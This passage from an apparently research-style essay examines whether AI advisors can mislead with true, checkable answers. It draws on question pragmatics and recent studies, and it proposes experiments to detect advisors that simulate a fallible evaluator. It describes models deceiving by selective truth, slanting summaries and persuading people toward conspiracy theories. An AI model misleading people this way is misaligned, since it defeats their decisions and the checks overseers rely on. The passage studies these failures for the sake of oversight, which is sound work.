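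The false descriptions might work as a code that the second model learns to read. Or they might score well because they convey how the text ends. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and a system trained to describe only the ending did nearly as well, explaining 67%. Either way, a good score for rebuilding activations is little evidence that a description is true.

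### What would settle it

Researchers could measure how often training produces simulators by choosing an evaluator who knows less than they do. In the code example, they could use an engineer or a weak program that misses certain kinds of bug. They would first confirm that the advisor can detect these bugs when rewarded for doing so. Otherwise, a wrong answer might only mean that the advisor missed the bug too.

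They would then train many advisors from different random starting points, using only code that the evaluator labels correctly, and test them on the bugs it misses. If nearly all the advisors were honest, and larger models were honest at least as often as smaller ones, the assumption of indifference would matter little in practice. If simulators became more common as models grew, the worry that simulating people gets relatively easier would seem justified. They would also add a learnable mistake to one label in 1,000, then one in 100, to see how many mistakes it takes before advisors start to copy them.

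The same advisors would provide a fairer test of methods that look inside a model. Researchers could give an auditor a mixture of honest advisors and simulators, with only the labels the evaluator could have supplied, and ask the auditor to tell them apart. Unlike the models with secret words, the simulators would not have been trained to hide anything. The auditor's method should also have to beat both the same method without access to activations and a reader who sees only the text.

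A method that passed the test might still fail on an advisor much more capable than any in the experiment. But researchers could repeat the test with each new generation of models, as long as they could still find bugs that the evaluator misses.

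## Can a true and checked answer still mislead?

Suppose an advisor passes every test of honesty. A doctor asks it whether drug A is safe for her patient, it says yes, and a laboratory confirms this. She gives the drug, which is safe but has no effect on the patient's illness. The advisor knew the drug wouldn't work but didn't tell her, because she had asked only whether it was safe.

People disagree about whether this advisor has done its job. On the machine-checking view it has, because its verdict was correct and the doctor could confirm it without trusting anyone. On this view, the doctor was responsible for choosing to ask whether the drug works. Linguists who study conversation tend to think a good answer must also help with whatever the asker is trying to do.

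### What an answer is worth

The linguist van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, argues that people ask questions to resolve a decision. He describes the decision by the acts the asker could choose, how likely she thinks each state of the world is, and how good each act would be in each state. The value of a question Q is then

value(Q) = Σ P(q) × max EU(a | q) − max EU(a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers q, and EU(a) is the expected utility of act a. In words, it is what she can expect from choosing the best act after hearing the answer, minus what she can expect from choosing now.

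Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients. Treatment B cures 90% of patients who have a certain genetic marker and 20% of those who don't. Half of all patients have the marker.

| | Marker | No marker | Marker unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Treatment B | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Best choice | B | A | A |

If the doctor has to choose now, she gives A and expects a 60% chance of a cure. If she first asks whether the patient has the marker, she expects a 75% chance (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60). The question is therefore worth 15 extra cures per 100 patients. A question about the patient's blood group is worth nothing if neither treatment depends on it, even if the answer comes with a proof.

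A useful answer doesn't have to reduce the uncertainty that the asker is worried about. In an example from *Comparing Questions and Answers* (van Rooij, 2009), John will enjoy a party only if Mary comes, and he thinks there is an even chance that she will. Going has an expected utility of 3.5 and staying home has 4, so he plans to stay home. Then he learns that Mary would welcome his advances. He still thinks the chance that she comes is even, but going now has an expected utility of 6, so he goes.

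### One example or the full list

The asker's purpose also determines whether she wants one example or all of them. Van Rooy imagines a tourist in Amsterdam who asks where he can buy an Italian newspaper. It might be sold only in the north, only in the south, or in both, and he thinks these three cases are equally likely. Finding a newspaper is worth 2 to him, and he doesn't mind which way he walks. If he picks a direction without an answer, his expected value is 4/3. Hearing one correct place guarantees him 2, and so does hearing the full list. Either answer therefore improves his expected value by 2/3, so he wants the shorter one.

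By the same reasoning, a doctor who would be equally happy with any safe drug needs the name of only one, but the full list is more useful if the pharmacy may run out of that drug.

When one example isn't enough, the advisor's choice of example can matter. In another of van Rooy's cases, someone asks who is sick, C or D, and has three acts to choose from. The three possible situations are equally likely.

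| Who is sick | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Only D | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Without an answer, act 2 is best, with an expected utility of 3. The full list of who is sick raises this to 5, so the list is worth 2. If the answerer names only one sick person, the question's value depends on whom he names when both are sick. It is still worth 2 if he names D, but only 1 if he names C, because the asker then chooses act 1. Both answers are true, but the question is worth twice as much when he names D.

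### Partial answers from an expert

Van Rooy's method measures the value of a question from the asker's point of view, before she knows the truth. It works less well as a guide for an expert who does know something. Benz (2004), in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, notes that under van Rooy's first measure, an answer has value only if it changes what the asker will do, so telling her that her plan is right counts as worthless. Van Rooy later adopted a measure that favors answers raising her expectations, but these can badly mislead her.

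Benz returns to the tourist, this time during a strike. The tourist thinks the station is slightly more likely to have Italian newspapers than a shop called the Palace. The expert knows that the Palace has received British newspapers but no Italian ones. If the expert says "The Palace has received foreign newspapers", the tourist will think his chances are much better there and go to the Palace, but he won't find any Italian newspapers.

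The doctor could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the advisor knows that her patient lacks the marker, but says only, "Six in ten people from this patient's village have the marker." This is true, and she can check it. She now estimates treatment B's chance of success as 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62, slightly better than A's 0.60, so she switches to B. Because her patient lacks the marker, the switch lowers the chance of a cure from 60% to 20%.

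Benz's solution is to judge answers by what the expert knows. The expert considers only statements he is certain of. For each one, he works out what the asker would do after hearing it and how well that would turn out, given everything he knows. He then picks the statement that leads to the best result. By this rule, the statistic about the village scores 0.20, while saying nothing scores 0.60. Telling the doctor that her patient lacks the marker also scores 0.60, since she would give A.

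The rule also explains why a partial answer is sometimes the best available. If the expert knows only that the station has no Italian newspapers, he should say so, and the tourist will try the Palace. This works because there are just two places to try. With twenty drugs to choose from, "Drug C is not safe" would help the doctor much less.

To apply the rule, the expert has to know what the asker believes. Suppose the tourist would rather go to the station, and the expert has learned that the Palace has Italian newspapers. The expert also knows that both shops use the same supplier, so the station probably has the newspapers too, but the tourist thinks they use different suppliers. If he hears only about the Palace, he will go there, although the station would have suited him better.

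### What listeners add to the words

Potts (2007) gives a simpler example, adapted from Solan and Tiersma, in the lecture *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*. A man who has lost his wallet asks a friend whether she knows where it is. She truthfully replies that she saw it on the kitchen table earlier, but it is now in her pocket.

Taken literally, her reply doesn't answer the question. He understands it as "No, but I saw it on the kitchen table" because he assumes that she is trying to help and would tell him if she knew more. Checking her sentence wouldn't expose the deception, because he added the false part, the "No".

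The computer scientist Aravind Joshi proposed that a speaker who plans to say something that may imply a falsehood should add whatever is needed to keep the listener from inferring it. *Preventing False Inferences*, by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, applies this rule to systems that answer questions. It covers askers who had no false beliefs to begin with, unlike Kaplan's work, which deals with false presumptions that a literal answer leaves uncorrected.

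Some false conclusions come from assuming that a case is normal. Suppose most associate professors have tenure, but Sam doesn't. If someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor, the answer should be "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." Similarly, suppose a new user asks an expert how to leave a mail program. Pressing the return key will work now because she has read all her messages, but it won't always work. If the expert doesn't mention this, she will probably try it again later and get stuck.

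A correct answer can also mislead because people expect an expert to mention helpful alternatives. For example, a student who is doing badly asks after the deadline, "Can I drop this course?" "No" is correct, but he may conclude that nothing can be done, when he could still ask for more time to finish the work. The expert should say, "No, but you can take an incomplete." If the student could drop the course but had a better option, the expert should say, "Yes, but" and then give that option.

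No system can anticipate every conclusion a person might draw, so Joshi and colleagues limit the duty to false conclusions that the system can detect using the knowledge it consulted for its direct answer. This limit is sensible for a university database but may be too narrow for a medical advisor, which could establish that drug A is safe without considering whether it works.

### The same "why" can ask for different things

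Why-questions leave particularly large gaps for the listener to fill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen holds that what a why-question asks depends on both the contrast (why this rather than that) and the kind of reason wanted.

An advisor can mislead with a true answer by explaining an easier contrast than the one it was asked about. If ten people have the same untreated disease and chance alone gives one of them a complication, nothing explains why he got it and the other nine didn't. But the disease does explain why he got it and people who never had the disease didn't. A doctor who asked about the other nine may hear "Because he had the disease" and think her question has been answered.

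The kind of reason matters too, because someone who asks "why" may want a cause, a purpose, a motive or a justification. Suppose the doctor asks why the night staff gave her patient drug B, and the advisor says, "Because a test showed that he had the marker." That may accurately describe the staff's motive, but the doctor will probably take it as a justification, and the advisor may know that it is a poor one because the test is unreliable. She can avoid both problems by asking for exactly what she wants, for example, "Was there good reason to give him B instead of A?"

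### Do AI systems work out what the asker wants?

*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a café for iced tea. The café has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A good barista says no and offers the iced coffee.

The researchers used data on how people answered 30 questions like this. People mentioned the best substitute in 52% of replies, a similar but less suitable item in 18%, everything available in 10%, and nothing in 20%. The researchers compared several ways of getting GPT-4o-mini to match this pattern. Versions that first inferred what the customer might want and then chose a suitable reply came closer than a single prompt that described the reasoning with one worked example. This suggests that inferring the purpose as a separate step helps, but the test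 measured how closely the replies resembled people's, and people often failed to offer the best substitute.

In early 2026 a much simpler question became famous. Someone wants to wash his car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should he walk or drive? He has to drive, since the car needs to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted the question tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

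*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on this question and two similar ones. Six of them together got 9 of 108 prompts right, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18. Hiding or changing the distance moved every model toward "drive", whereas changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such errors to salience bias, in which the distance draws attention away from the purpose. It quotes one reply saying that the only reason to drive would be trouble with walking.

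These models failed even though the asker had stated his purpose. But the test with seven models compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the immediate next word, so the models had no chance to reason first. Reasoning can help a lot. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that set out a reasoning procedure led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer correctly in all 100 trials. When the same procedure was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. A newer model that says "drive" may have seen the question before, so researchers would need new examples to test whether the problem persists.

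### Changing beliefs with selected truths

An advisor that correctly infers the asker's purpose could still mislead her with true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for it. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 4.55 points when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments.

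Part of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against it. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Selective truth didn't account for all of this, since about 6% of the model's claims were still false. But even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 5 points.

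Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion it supports. The instruction to be accurate improved local truth much more reliably than global truth. It does seem possible for a model to meet a stricter standard that covers the conclusion too. In a later experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theories anyway, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

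Models can also slant an account while leaving out almost nothing. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models the same six facts about a decision, three favorable and three unfavorable, and asked for a summary. They then repeated the request with an institution's goal added, such as getting more people to sign up. The models still included about 99% of the facts on each side, but every model put favorable facts earlier and described the facts in ways that suited the institution, such as calling a cost of up to $8,900 "just $8,900". The effect was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

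A checklist of facts would have missed nearly all of this. The scores describe the summaries, but they don't measure how much the summaries would change a reader's decision.

Persuaders who are free to lie seldom rely on truth alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and AI systems tried to talk others into wrong answers. They used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4%. This is somewhat reassuring about today's persuaders, but it is weak evidence about an advisor whose every statement will be checked, because such an advisor may be able to mislead only by being selective about which truths it tells. The study's judges also agreed less about misleading statements than about any other kind, so misleading statements would be hard to police.

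AI judges are not obviously a better defense. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed 14 models true fragments of news about real events. The models often accepted rumors that the fragments didn't establish, and 12 of the 14 did so more than 65% of the time. After reading that someone had counted 13 people, one model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

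Acceptance of the rumor stayed above 50% even when five copies took a majority vote or another model reviewed their reports. The copies had all seen the same fragments, so their agreement added no evidence. Checking whether any single post directly supported the rumor worked better, raising accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. That check suits simple facts such as a count, but it would be harder to apply to a medical conclusion that properly depends on combining several findings.

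### Who decides what the doctor needs?

One objection is that guessing people's purposes gives an advisor discretion over what to tell them. In another of Benz's examples, someone in Berlin wants to take the next train to Potsdam and asks where he can buy a ticket. A helpful stranger might name a shop, take him there or hand him a ticket. The stranger might also say, "There are no controllers on the trains today." This answer is useful if the traveler only wants to reach Potsdam, but it assumes he is willing to ride without paying.

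The further an advisor looks beyond the question, the more such choices it makes for the asker. If a doctor asks about a drug's side effects, the advisor might decide that she really wants a calm patient, and play down a frightening risk.

Benz's rule also assumes that the expert and the asker want the same outcome, which people can't assume about an advisor they don't trust. Under the rule, the advisor chooses its words for their effect on what the listener does next. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this, because an advisor could use its answers to change the outcome. So the doctor can't simply combine the most helpful advisor with the most disinterested one.

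One reply is that an advisor that takes questions literally also has discretion. When C and D are both sick and the asker wants one name, the advisor has to choose which to give. If it ignores the asker's purpose, it still has to choose, but it is less likely to choose well.

Joshi's rule suggests a compromise, since "No, but" adds to the direct answer without replacing it. The doctor gets what she asked for and can check it, and she can ignore the rest if the advisor has misjudged her purpose. This protects her from an advisor that answers some other question, but not from slanted wording or from additions that create a false impression. In the marker example, the advisor could choose to add the village statistic to any answer.

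The doctor could also make the decision herself. She would list the treatments and decide how much each outcome matters, then ask the advisor only for the probabilities. In the example, she needs to know how often each treatment works with and without the marker, and whether this patient has it. Once she sees that her choice depends on the marker, she can tell that a statistic about the village is no substitute. But this works only for treatments she thinks to list.

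A doctor who doesn't want to reveal her purpose, or doesn't yet know it, can ask a more detailed question. Van Rooij cites a theorem, a special case of a result by the statistician David Blackwell, about questions that have one complete answer in every possible world. One such question is worth at least as much as another for every possible decision if and only if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. "Which of the three drugs are safe?" is therefore never worth less than "Is drug A safe?" The theorem assumes that answers are true and take no time or effort to get. But the doctor has to read and check them, and a full list of everything relevant about three drugs could easily take more effort than it is worth.

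The advisor should probably answer her question directly first, then make additions that it labels as guesses about what she wants. She could then ask a second advisor, "Is there a true fact that would make me choose a different treatment?" If the second advisor gains by changing her mind, as in a debate, it has a reason to mention that her patient lacks the marker. It also has a reason to offer a misleading statistic of its own, so the first advisor would need a chance to reply.

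Researchers could test this by scoring advisors on the decisions people make, as well as on whether each statement is true. Doctors could treat simulated patients using direct answers alone, direct answers with additions, or full lists. Half of the doctors would have an advisor rewarded for cures, and the other half would have one rewarded for sales of treatment B but allowed to say only true things. If additions saved more patients in the first group than died because of them in the second, the benefit of letting advisors guess the purpose of a question would outweigh the harm from the discretion this gives them, at least if the two kinds of advisor were equally common. If doctors with the advisor rewarded for sales did worse with additions than with direct answers alone, a hospital that couldn't tell which kind of advisor it had would have good reason to prefer one that gives only direct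 answers.
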